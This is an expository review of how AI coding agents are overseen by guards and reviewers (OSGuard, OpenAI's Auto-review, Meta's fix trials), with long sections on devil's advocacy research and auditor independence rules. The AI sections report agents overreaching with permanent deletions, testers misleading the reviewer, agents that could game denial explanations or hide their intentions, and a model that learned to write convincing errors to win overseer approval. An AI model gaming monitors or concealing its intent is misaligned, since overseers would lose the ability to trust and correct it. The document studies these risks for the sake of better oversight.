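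**Hazards that the guard misses.** A similar feedback loop achieved much less in *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026). Its tasks are harmless requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. For example, a user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser, and the quickest method also deletes the rest of the browsing history. The guard labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and gives a brief reason if it blocks one. After a block, the agent has two more tries before the task ends.

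The best of the guards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 separate actions correctly. It was right about every action from ordinary tasks but only about half of those from tasks with an added hazard. In 45 complete tasks with such hazards, the results were:

| | Completed safely | Completed with harm | Stopped after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 28 | 17 | – |
| With the guard | 28 | 15 | 2 |

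The guard turned one harmful run into a safe one, stopped another harmful run, and stopped one that would have been safe. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guards to detect. A guard's feedback can't warn an agent about a danger the guard hasn't detected. Many faults in Naik and colleagues' scenarios were visible in the form of the action, such as a missing ID, whereas in the browser example the guard has to detect that deleting the whole history would destroy something the user wants to keep.

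### Auto-review at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a guard, Auto-review, on its own staff's work. It rules on Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox and explains each denial. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720.
- It denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of these denials and stopped to ask the user after 3.

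If people had approved actions by hand, they would have had to answer all 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues say this burden is dangerous because tired users approve commands they don't understand or switch off the restrictions.

The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denied actions were dangerous. In another sample, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had themselves approved. At that rate it would deny six or seven out of 720 acceptable requests, so most of the seven denials may have been false alarms. If so, the explanations were useful because they made false alarms less disruptive. Across OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials. Trębacz and colleagues didn't compare these with denials that gave no reason, and Codex might have found some of the safer routes without an explanation.

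Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that Auto-review denies, mostly on artificial cases. Recall was 90.3% for cases in which Codex overreached, for example by deleting something permanently, and 99.3% for cases in which an attacker misled Codex. On a third set, made up of hard cases, recall was 96.1%, counting a session as caught if Auto-review would have denied at least one of its actions. Auto-review's false-positive rate, the share of dangerous cases it accepted, was therefore between about 1% and 10%. Recall may be higher or lower on dangers that nobody simulated.

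OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could also write a request that looks harmless.

Explaining denials could make this last problem worse. An agent that learns why the reviewer refused a request can use the explanation to find a safer action or to justify the same action better. OpenAI watches for attempts to game Auto-review and automatically ends a session after repeated denials, which limits how much an agent can learn about the reviewer by trial and error within one session.

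### When a comment on code is worth making

Programmers abandon a code reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so for OpenAI's reviewer Trębacz and colleagues set out to maximise

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that the comment is right or wrong. Setting the value above zero and rearranging shows how likely to be right a comment must be:

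P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a bug would take up five hours of the shop's programmers' time, checking the comment takes 20 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. The comment is worth making if it has at least a 10% chance of being right (30/310). If checking takes an hour, the threshold rises to 23% (70/310). A comment about untidy wording that would save 15 minutes isn't worth 20 minutes of checking, even if it is certain to be right.

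The reviewer's comments can be slow to check. In a talk, Trębacz described thinking that one was wrong and discovering, after an hour of investigation, that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found it hard to judge those on code they didn't maintain. The overseer's work therefore needs checking too, and this takes more effort as the faults become subtler.

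OpenAI chose to have its reviewer make fewer comments, accepting that it would miss more bugs. Giving the reviewer access to the whole codebase and letting it run code eased this tradeoff, because it then found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms.

**Comments on AI-written code.** The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that Codex writes by itself. The author changes the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that oversight hasn't weakened much. The rate for Codex's code could be lower because the comments on it are less often right, or because people care less about code they didn't write. The rates also don't account for bugs that the reviewer didn't mention.

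In a more controlled test, Trębacz and colleagues limited the reviewer's thinking tokens and measured how many problems it found from a set that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. This supports the view that checking code takes less compute than writing it, at least for known bugs.

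However, the reviewer found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in code written by people, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so the reviewer may be prone to the oversights that produced the bugs. The test can't show whether it is, because it includes only problems that somebody had already found. If Codex learned to write bugs that neither the earlier reviewer nor a person could see, the measured recall wouldn't change.

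Larger budgets also help newer reviewers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All three accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high effort than at low. For Opus, the largest, medium effort worked as well as high. The models may have remembered some of Django's real fixes, which are public, so they might do worse on a company's private code.

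OpenAI also worries that programmers may treat a review without comments as proof that their code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer of the company's accepted changes now need to be repaired afterward, but much else at OpenAI changed over the same period, including the models that write the code.

### Meta's trials of suggested fixes

The best evidence about the drawbacks of suggesting alternatives comes from Meta. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a system in which a human reviewer comments on a colleague's code and an AI model suggests an alternative by writing a patch that carries out the comment. The colleague can apply the patch, edit it or ignore it.

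Meta tested this in two randomised trials in late 2024, each comparing the system with a control group that got no AI patches. The system used GPT-4o in both trials. In the first, authors and reviewers both saw the patches. In the second, the page hid each patch from reviewers unless they chose to open it.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Reviewers saw the patches | Patches hidden from reviewers |
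|---|---|---|
| Time the code spent in review | +5.5% (p = 0.029) | +0.42% (p = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% (p well below 0.001) | +1.24% (p = 0.66) |
| Total time from submission to decision | +3.0% (p = 0.095) | +0.26% (p = 0.67) |

Reviews in the first trial took longer when the page showed more patches, even if nobody accepted or rejected them. Engineers said they felt they had to check each patch before approving the code. They felt responsible for this second piece of code, which their comments had created. Maddila and colleagues ask whether reviewers should take on fixing authors' code, and answer "perhaps not".

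Hiding the patches from reviewers appears to have removed the delay. Authors applied the patches in response to 10.53% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.71% in the first trial. The reviewers' extra checking evidently hadn't made authors more willing to use the patches.

These trials leave some doubt about the size of the improvement. The p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so the second trial can't rule out a delay almost as large as the first one's. Neither trial compared the two ways of showing patches directly. More importantly, Meta measured how long reviews took but not how many bugs reached its products. Time spent checking an AI's patch isn't wasted if the patch is wrong. When the patch is hidden, the author might be the only person who checks it closely before it goes back for approval.

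### What acceptance rates can show

After the trials, Meta released two improved models, one after the other, to all its engineers. The share of comments for which authors applied the AI patch rose from 10.5% to 16.1% and then to 19.8%. There was no control group, but the better models probably explain much of such a large increase over a few months.

However, acceptance is an imperfect measure of accuracy. In a test on 206 comments that senior engineers had selected, the last model's patch exactly matched the human author's eventual code 68% of the time. In daily use, authors applied its patches less than a third as often. Everyday comments may be less clear than the selected ones, and authors may prefer to write a fix themselves. Meta's method also misses some patches that authors copy and then rework.

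Accepting a comment or a fix can mean different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the fault. It cites a figure from Google, where code authors dealt with 7.5% of reviewers' comments by applying an AI-written edit, and one from the appliance maker Beko, where they marked 73.8% of the AI reviewer's comments as resolved. The two figures don't show which company's system is better, because authors can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code.

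Independent researchers face the same difficulty. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations, in which AI reviewers made 88,011 specific code suggestions and people made 25,673. The study counted 5,518 of the AI suggestions and 3,467 of the human ones as adopted, meaning that the final code was closer to the suggestion than to the original code. This measure includes fixes that programmers retyped, but it also counts wrong suggestions that misled them as successes.

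Acceptance rates also depend on how cautious the reviewer is. A reviewer that mentions only obvious bugs will have most of its comments accepted but will miss all the subtle ones. If the author is a model that defers to its reviewer, the rate can approach 100% whether or not the reviewer is right.

OpenAI and Meta both reported on systems they had built, and they chose which figures to publish. But Meta published a trial in which its own product slowed people down, which makes its account more believable. Neither company has reported a trial that randomly assigned code changes to receive a verdict, a critique or a suggested fix, and then counted the bugs that turned up in each group over the following months. Such a trial could show whether an overseer's proposals improve the code.

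## Experiments with human critics and human reviewers

Management researchers compared critiques with suggested alternatives decades before AI models wrote code. They studied people making business plans and asked whether someone who challenges a plan should also have to propose another.

### Two ways to challenge a plan

Suppose the online shop's managers propose opening a second warehouse. In devil's advocacy, somebody has the job of finding fault with the proposal. This critic might point out that it assumes sales will keep growing at last year's rate. The managers can then fix the proposal, drop it or go ahead anyway.

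In dialectical inquiry, the challenger must also offer a counter-plan based on opposing assumptions. For example, the challenger might assume that sales are about to level off and propose that the shop spend the money on faster delivery from its existing warehouse. The two sides debate, and the managers then write a final plan that may draw on both.

Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969) brought dialectical inquiry into business planning. Mason wanted a planning method to expose the assumptions under a plan, so that managers can reconsider them, and to suggest better ones. A devil's advocate can expose assumptions without offering a plan of their own. Dialectical inquiry uses a counter-plan to suggest better assumptions.

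*An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason tried the method in a company whose top executives had split into two camps. Mason presented the case for each side's plan and showed that every piece of data about the company could support either one, so the executives were disagreeing about assumptions. They then wrote a new plan. Nobody could tell whether it was better than the plan they would have written without the debate.

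*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (Cosier, Ruble and Aplin, 1978) made a similar objection to the field studies in general. People had mostly reacted well to dialectical inquiry, but no study had shown that it led to better plans or performance. In an early experiment that Simko describes, 84 business students made predictions with the help of advisers who either contradicted each other or broadly agreed. The students found conflicting advice more helpful, but it didn't make their predictions measurably more accurate.

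### Cosier's doubts about the counter-plan

Cosier, Ruble and Aplin then ran a controlled test. According to Simko, 108 students each managed a simulated shop that sold two products, and made eight rounds of decisions about prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, they began receiving different kinds of help. The researchers measured profits in three simulated markets.

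| Condition | What the students received | Markets in which devil's advocacy earned more |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A plan and a critique of it | – |
| Dialectical inquiry | A plan and a counter-plan | 3 of 3 |
| Expert | A plan alone | 3 of 3 |
| Control | No advice | 2 of 3 |

Students who read a critique did better than students who read a counter-plan, but in one market they did no better than students who got no advice.

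Cosier argued in a separate article that the counter-plan might be unnecessary. Dialectical inquiry, unlike devil's advocacy, requires somebody to propose another plan. If the benefit comes from examining a plan's assumptions, a critique alone may be enough.

A counter-plan might even hinder the review. In another experiment that Simko describes, Schwenk and Cosier had 96 business students predict companies' price/earnings ratios (share price divided by profit per share) from three financial figures. They concluded that a critique leads people to examine the assumptions behind the expert's plan and go back to the data, whereas two contradictory plans encourage them to pick one and accept its assumptions. In the shop example, a manager who hears only that sales may level off has to look at the sales figures, but one who also hears about faster delivery may start comparing warehouses with delivery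 vans.

Working planners seemed to have the same difficulty. Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, randomly assigned 32 planners from United Way of America, a charity, to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. All wrote a report on the same case, and the reports from the dialectical group were generally worse. According to Simko, the judges also thought these reports avoided risk too much. But an even split would put only eight planners in each condition, and an experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only very large differences.

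The results were mixed. Cosier ran an experiment that varied the kind of decision and the difficulty of the goal, and found no significant difference overall between the two methods. How well people did with a counter-plan seemed to depend on the kind of decision.

The experimenters also supplied the plans, critiques and counter-plans, so a weak counter-plan could have made the method look weak. Such an experiment tests the effect of reading a particular critique or alternative, but not how good the participants' own critiques or alternatives would have been.

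### The dispute over how to carry out the methods

Supporters of dialectical inquiry objected that these experiments hadn't tested it. Mason and his collaborator Ian Mitroff wanted people with a stake in the outcome to argue with each other and so invent options that neither side had started with. A student who reads two plans alone has no one to argue with and little reason to invent a third plan. Simko points out that the shop experiment left out the debate, and isn't surprised that United Way planners who worked alone wrote cautious reports.

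The objection is reasonable, but the earlier evidence is still weak. The field studies included the debate but had no comparison group, while the early experiments had comparison groups but left out the debate. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that the same split had lasted for fifty years, with case and field studies supporting dialectical inquiry and experiments favouring devil's advocacy. Results also depended partly on whether participants took an active part or just received material. Fjermestad adds that managers led the process in the field studies but not in the experiments.

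Much of the disagreement therefore concerns two different activities that are both called dialectical inquiry. An AI overseer that rejects a patch and proposes an alternative is doing roughly what Cosier tested. In dialectical inquiry as Mason meant it, the author and the overseer would argue over the assumptions about the shop behind each patch, and then write a third patch.

### What a reviewer sees first

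The order in which people read competing advice may affect what they decide. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of this effect in their experiment, and argued that it cast serious doubt on how earlier researchers had carried out both methods. Many of those researchers had used prediction tasks like the one with price/earnings ratios. If students always read the expert's plan before the counter-plan, they might give too much weight to the first plan or to the second. An experimenter could then mistake the effect of the order for an effect of the counter-plan.

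A person reviewing an AI model's recommendation is in much the same position as the students in the expert condition, who received a plan with no criticism of it. The reviewer may anchor on the recommendation, as Zhou's AI judges did until they had to write down their own answer. An obvious safeguard is to have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the recommendation.

Cosier's shop game came close to this arrangement. The students made two rounds of decisions before any advice arrived, so they had some experience to compare it with. But every group did this, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first made the advice more or less useful. A proper test would give one group the advice at once and another group the same advice after a first decision. It would include both good and bad advice, because reviewers who stick to their first judgement would avoid some of the adviser's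 mistakes but also reject some of its corrections.

Researchers could run the same test with a critique or a list of evidence in place of the recommendation. In the shop game, adding a critique to a plan worked better than giving the plan alone. No group received only a critique or only evidence, so the result doesn't show whether an AI in a hospital or a software company should withhold its recommendation and offer reasons for doubt instead.

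### Groups that argue among themselves

Later experiments had people carry out the methods in groups. The best known is by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, who in 1986 compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus. Roberto (2001), in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*, describes a classroom exercise that uses the same three procedures:

- **Consensus:** members exchange ideas freely and look for a solution that everybody can accept.
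- **Devil's advocacy:** one subgroup makes a proposal, and the other questions every part of it.
- **Dialectical inquiry:** two subgroups develop opposing proposals, then meet to debate their assumptions and recommendations.

Groups that used either form of conflict examined their assumptions more critically, according to Roberto's summary of the 1986 results. Consensus groups got on better and were more committed to their decisions.

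Greater commitment to a plan doesn't make the plan better. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average work of its members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than that average, but consensus groups didn't. The members of a consensus group might therefore have done about as well alone. But the average is an easy standard to beat, and a group should also do better than its best member to justify meeting.

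*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) offers the most useful comparison for deciding whether to propose alternatives. Middle managers who were rising quickly in their companies used the methods more than once. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to significantly better decisions than consensus, and members reported rethinking more of their own assumptions, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. The researchers found no differences between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. The counter-plan used in dialectical inquiry therefore gave no detectable advantage, even though participants produced their own criticisms and plans, unlike in the early experiments.

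As the managers gained experience, they also made better decisions, worked faster and reacted better to the procedures. Experiments with a single session may therefore underestimate all three.

One later experiment favoured dialectical inquiry. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game instead of a written case. Judges had scored the earlier groups' plans, and the researchers wanted results that didn't depend on opinion. Groups that used dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than groups that used devil's advocacy or consensus. Chanin and Simko take this as evidence of better long-term planning, but the amount a company invests doesn't show how well it performs, since it can spend too much on factories.

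The samples were also tiny. The 64 students formed 16 groups, four for each method and four for a control condition, and the 32 managers formed only two groups for each. People in the same group influence each other, so each group counts as roughly one observation. Participants were more satisfied with the conflict methods than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result. Chanin and Simko report that participants found dialectical inquiry exhilarating.

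Chanin and Simko doubted that people in a real company would be willing to contradict a colleague's plan completely. They proposed that the two subgroups write their plans and then swap them, so each argues for the other's. Simko tested this version, dialectical exchange, on undergraduates, graduate students and managers. It did about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, and both did better than consensus. Participants noticed much less conflict with the exchange.

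### Schwenk's attempt to settle the matter

When studies are this small, a reader who counts the significant results can reach the wrong conclusion. Schwenk, who had run some of the experiments with Cosier, therefore turned to meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of the effects. A common measure is

d = (average score with one method − average score with the other) / standard deviation

Suppose five experiments each compare two methods, with 16 people assigned to each method, and all five find a moderate advantage (d = 0.5) for the same one. None of the results is statistically significant on its own, so a reviewer who counts significant results will report five failures. But if the methods were equally good, a combined result at least this strong would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times.

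In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. In a later article, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk summarise past research as showing that both methods improve performance compared with an expert's unchallenged plan.

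Combining studies makes an estimate more precise. But if most of the experiments omitted the debate, a meta-analysis of them gives a good estimate of the effects of reading a counter-plan and provides little evidence about the effects of arguing over one.

*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a review of methods for intelligence analysts that drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, also reports moderate to strong evidence that devil's advocacy works, and that conflict tends to improve analysis. But analysts don't always use such methods. A 2004 US law requires them to use structured techniques, yet one in three of the 80 analysts surveyed at an American agency reported never doing so. Analysts who were trained in the techniques or thought them valuable were more likely to use them.

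### The case for asking for an alternative

A critique can miss that a sound plan is the wrong one. The second warehouse might open on time, make a profit and have no flaw that a devil's advocate could find, yet faster delivery might have earned twice as much. Ellerman (2025) makes this argument in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations* using opportunity cost, the value of the best option that a choice rules out. Ellerman argues that a project should be compared with the best other use of the same resources, not with doing nothing. Since a plan's sponsors rarely want to make that comparison, the devil's advocate has to make it.

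Ellerman argues, without an experiment, that examining a plan's assumptions shows whether the plan will work but not whether something else would work better. Cosier's argument leaves this out. An AI overseer reviewing a patch could likewise find every line correct and miss that a much simpler design would have done the job. Ellerman admits that designing the best alternative is often very difficult. This is a bigger obstacle for an overseer that is weaker than the patch's author.

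Ellerman also describes how an official critic can become useless. Managers may tolerate only objections that leave the plan's main assumptions alone, or the criticism may turn into a ritual. Other employees may stop raising doubts because criticism is somebody else's job, much as OpenAI worries that programmers will relax when its reviewer makes no comments. Ellerman suggests rotating the role among staff and asking people to argue for positions they don't hold.

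### When the challenger is weaker than the planner

In all these experiments, the planners and the challengers were about equally able. A little algebra shows how much a counter-plan's value depends on their relative ability. Let p be the chance that the counter-plan is better than the original, and s the chance that the decision-maker picks the better plan. For simplicity, suppose that s is the same whichever plan is better, and that switching to a better plan gains as much as switching to a worse one loses.

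1. Without a counter-plan, the original goes ahead.
2. With one, the decider switches to a better plan with probability p × s.
3. The decider switches to a worse plan with probability (1 − p) × (1 − s).
4. The counter-plan therefore helps on average if p × s > (1 − p) × (1 − s), which simplifies to

p + s > 1

When the planner and challenger are equally good, p is about one half, so a decider who chooses better than a coin toss will benefit from seeing a second plan. If a weaker challenger's plan is better only one time in ten, the decider has to choose correctly more than 90% of the time to benefit. A decider who knows that the challenger is weak can demand stronger reasons before switching, which limits the harm. The formula also doesn't account for combining the two plans, which was Mason's aim.

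The experiments thus tested counter-plans under favourable conditions, but counter-plans still showed no consistent advantage over critiques. This is a reason to doubt that a weak AI overseer should routinely write alternatives. The results are weaker support for having the overseer write critiques, because a critic as able as the plan's author can usually understand the plan well enough to find its faults, while a much less able overseer may not.

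The planners also had little opportunity to learn what their critics would miss. Most of the experiments were short, such as four students discussing a business case for an afternoon, and nobody rewarded a planner over thousands of attempts for getting plans past the same devil's advocate. Training rewards an AI model this way when the reward is the overseer's approval, which is how Zhou's model learned to write convincing errors. A method that improves plans written in good faith could therefore fail against a system that has adapted to it, and these experiments can't show whether it would.

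## What auditors may judge, recommend and do themselves

Company managers face auditors every year, and their pay may depend on the profit they report. Unlike students in a one-afternoon experiment, they have time to learn what auditors miss and a reason to exploit it. Regulators have therefore had to decide how much auditors may contribute to the accounts they judge.

### How an audit divides the work

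A company's management prepares its accounts, and an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, errors go through these steps:

1. The auditor keeps a list of misstatements, leaving out only the clearly trivial ones.
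2. The auditor reports them to management early enough for management to correct them.
3. Management decides what to correct.
4. The auditor checks the corrections and looks for errors that remain.
5. The auditor judges whether the uncorrected errors are material, meaning large or serious enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

If material errors remain, the auditor doesn't give a clean opinion. If the auditor can't gather enough evidence, they issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, which means they decline to give an opinion.

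The auditor thus gives a verdict and a critique. The critique often implies an alternative figure, because it includes the size of the error. Management can refuse to change the figure, but the auditor must then find out why. The PCAOB treats selective correction as a form of bias, for example when managers make only the corrections that raise reported profit.

Auditors can't check every transaction either, so they estimate the errors they haven't seen. If an auditor examines a representative tenth of a bank's loans and finds $50,000 of errors, the auditor estimates about $500,000 of errors across all the loans. The auditor can't assume that an error is a one-off, and has to consider whether it calls for more checks elsewhere.

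### The rules against auditing one's own work

Suppose the online shop sells shares to the public, and its auditor also keeps its books. If the auditor recorded a batch of refunds wrongly, it would have to find its own mistake during the audit and report it to the client.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, doesn't accept such an auditor as independent. In its independence rule, the SEC (2021) asks whether an arrangement gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client, or has the auditor audit their own work, act as management, or advocate for the client. The rule also lists services that auditors may not sell to the companies they audit, though the SEC (2022) later pointed out that the list is not exhaustive.

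Congress had put a similar list into law in section 201 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, available on the government's GovInfo site. The section forbids a firm to audit a public company while also providing it with bookkeeping, financial systems design, valuations, actuarial work, outsourced internal audit, management functions or several other services. The firm may sell the company services outside the list, such as tax advice, if the audit committee, the part of the company's board that oversees the audit, approves them first.

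The SEC's rule bars auditors from providing some services to the clients they audit, including bookkeeping and valuations, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the results. The ban is therefore meant to keep auditors from checking their own work, not because they are bad at valuation. The rule also lets an auditor help a client understand the methods and assumptions behind an actuarial figure, but not determine the figure.

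Accountants in many other countries follow an international code of ethics. IESBA's *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the board that writes the code, defines a self-review threat as the risk that a firm won't properly evaluate its own earlier judgement or work when an audit relies on it. A service might create this threat if

- its results will affect the accounts, the accounting records or the controls over them, and
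- the audit team will evaluate or rely on the judgements behind it.

For public interest entities, which include listed companies, the code bans any service that might create a self-review threat, even if the amounts involved are small. IESBA holds that no safeguard can reduce the threat enough. For other clients, a firm may be able to manage the threat by using separate staff for the service or having an uninvolved colleague review the work.

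As an exception to the ban, auditors may give advice about matters that come up during the audit, as long as they don't take over management's responsibilities. IESBA's examples include recommending better controls and proposing adjusting journal entries, which are corrections to the books. If management accepts a proposed entry, the auditor then checks accounts that contain the auditor's own figure. The code allows this, presumably because an auditor who could never say how to fix an error would be of little use.

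In the terms used for AI overseers, the rules for a public company's auditor come to this:

| Role | Equivalent in an audit | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The opinion on the accounts | Yes, this is the auditor's main job |
| Critique | The list of misstatements | Yes |
| Private answer | The auditor's own estimate of a figure | Yes |
| Suggested alternative | A proposed correction to the books | Yes, if management decides whether to make it |
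| Replacement | Preparing figures that the same firm will audit | No |

The statutory ban still appeared in a copy of the US Code stored in April 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US law, but regulators are reviewing their own rules. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, plans to update staff guidance, bring the PCAOB's rules into line with the SEC's and possibly revise the SEC's rules, with no proposal before 2027. In May, Hohl argued that the PCAOB doesn't need independence rules of its own, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). In June, he denied that the SEC wants to weaken the rules, Thomson Reuters (2026) reported. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* shows that its staff are drafting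 a proposal for the board to consider in early 2027.

The international ban also remains in force. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces the 2025 edition of the international code, and the main changes it lists concern tax planning, outside experts and sustainability reporting.

### An answer of the auditor's own

The ban on preparing the client's figures doesn't stop auditors from working out figures for comparison. They need to do this most for estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans, because no receipt or bank statement can settle the amount. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* lets auditors test an estimate in three ways, alone or in combination:

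- They can test the methods, data and assumptions that management used.
- They can develop an independent expectation, using some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions, and compare it with management's figure.
- They can compare the figure with what happened afterwards.

Take an invented bank that has lent $200 million to households. It estimates its losses as

expected loss = amount lent × chance of default × share lost after a default

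Management assumes that 4% of the loans will default and that the bank will lose half the money in each case. It therefore sets aside $200 million × 0.04 × 0.5 = $4 million.

An auditor who tests management's process might find that the 4% comes from years when unemployment was unusually low. An auditor who develops an independent estimate might conclude from recent data that between 5% and 6% of the loans will default, which gives a range of $5 million to $6 million. A third auditor might wait two months and count the borrowers who have stopped paying. Later events are evidence only if they reflect conditions on the date of the accounts, so this auditor must leave out defaults caused by a factory closure that nobody could have expected at the time.

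If the auditor's range runs from L to U and management's figure is x, AS 2810 in effect gives

misstatement = the larger of L − x and x − U, or zero if x is inside the range

The misstatement here is $5 million − $4 million = $1 million. Even if the auditor thinks $5.5 million is the best single estimate, management can correct the misstatement by raising its figure to $5 million. The auditor's answer limits what management may report but doesn't replace management's figure.

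A range allows several acceptable answers, unlike the exact match that some AI judges required. But a range from $3 million to $7 million would have included the original $4 million. The PCAOB therefore requires that the range contain only reasonable outcomes and that the auditor have enough evidence to support it.

Management could still choose the most flattering end of every range. The PCAOB has auditors look for this pattern even when each estimate is reasonable by itself. If the bank makes ten honest, independent estimates, each equally likely to fall on either side of the auditor's best figure, the chance that all ten favour higher profits is 1 in 1,024. Real estimates often share an economic forecast, so an honest company would produce this pattern more often than that, but it still deserves an explanation.

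An auditor's independent expectation may also rest on the company's own data and assumptions, which the PCAOB lets auditors reuse if they test them first. Suppose the bank's auditor accepts the assumption that the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, when the true share is 70%. If 5% to 6% of loans default, the bank will lose $7 million to $8.4 million. The corrected figure of $5 million is then at least $2 million too low, but comparing it with the auditor's range can't reveal the error because both use the same wrong assumption.

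### What auditors do in practice

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 experienced auditors and found that they mainly tested management's process, verifying its parts one by one instead of asking whether the estimate as a whole made sense. The researchers attribute this habit to institutional pressures, such as auditing standards and firms' own procedures, as well as to individual auditors' failings.

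Interviews with 24 people can't show how many wrong estimates auditors accept because of the habit. They also predate the current form of AS 2501, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020). But the new standard hasn't solved the problem. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) reports that inspectors still find faults in how auditors test estimates. Some auditors don't even identify the significant assumptions behind the company's figure.

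Auditors sometimes have good reason to test management's process instead of making their own estimate. The bank knows its borrowers better than the auditor does, and its model may be better than any the auditor could build in a few weeks. Checking the parts of an estimate can also reveal two errors that cancel out, which a comparison of totals would miss. But an auditor who only tests management's process may never question how management framed the problem.

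The PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a bulletin for auditors, warns that they may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. Experiments give grounds for this concern. In *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing* (1981), Joyce and Biddle asked practising auditors to estimate how many companies in 1,000 had serious fraud by executives. They first asked some whether the number was more than 10, and others whether it was more than 200. The first group's estimates averaged about 17 and the second group's about 43, although the numbers in the questions were not evidence of how common fraud was.

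Numbers from the client have a similar effect. *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (Kinney and Uecker, 1982) found that a client's unaudited figures influenced the range of values auditors would accept without investigating. *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) found that auditors were influenced by how serious management considered a weakness in the company's controls.

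These experiments measured judgements about short cases, and in a real audit colleagues and supervisors might correct some of the bias. The results still suggest that the order of work matters. AS 2501 doesn't require auditors to settle on an expectation before they see management's figure. It does require them to take account of the company's process, so they will often have seen the figure already. Auditors could commit to an answer first, as Zhou's AI judges did, by recording their own default rate before they open management's model.

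### Does selling advice weaken an audit?

The bans are based on the assumption that an auditor who also provides other services will judge less strictly. Researchers have tested this by comparing companies that paid their auditors a lot for other services with companies that paid little, and the results conflict.

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts. This can be a sign that managers have adjusted the accounts to reach a target. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that the company's business doesn't seem to explain.

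In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the link between non-audit fees and accruals and found that it depended on how researchers measured both. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied struggling companies and found no link between these fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might not survive.

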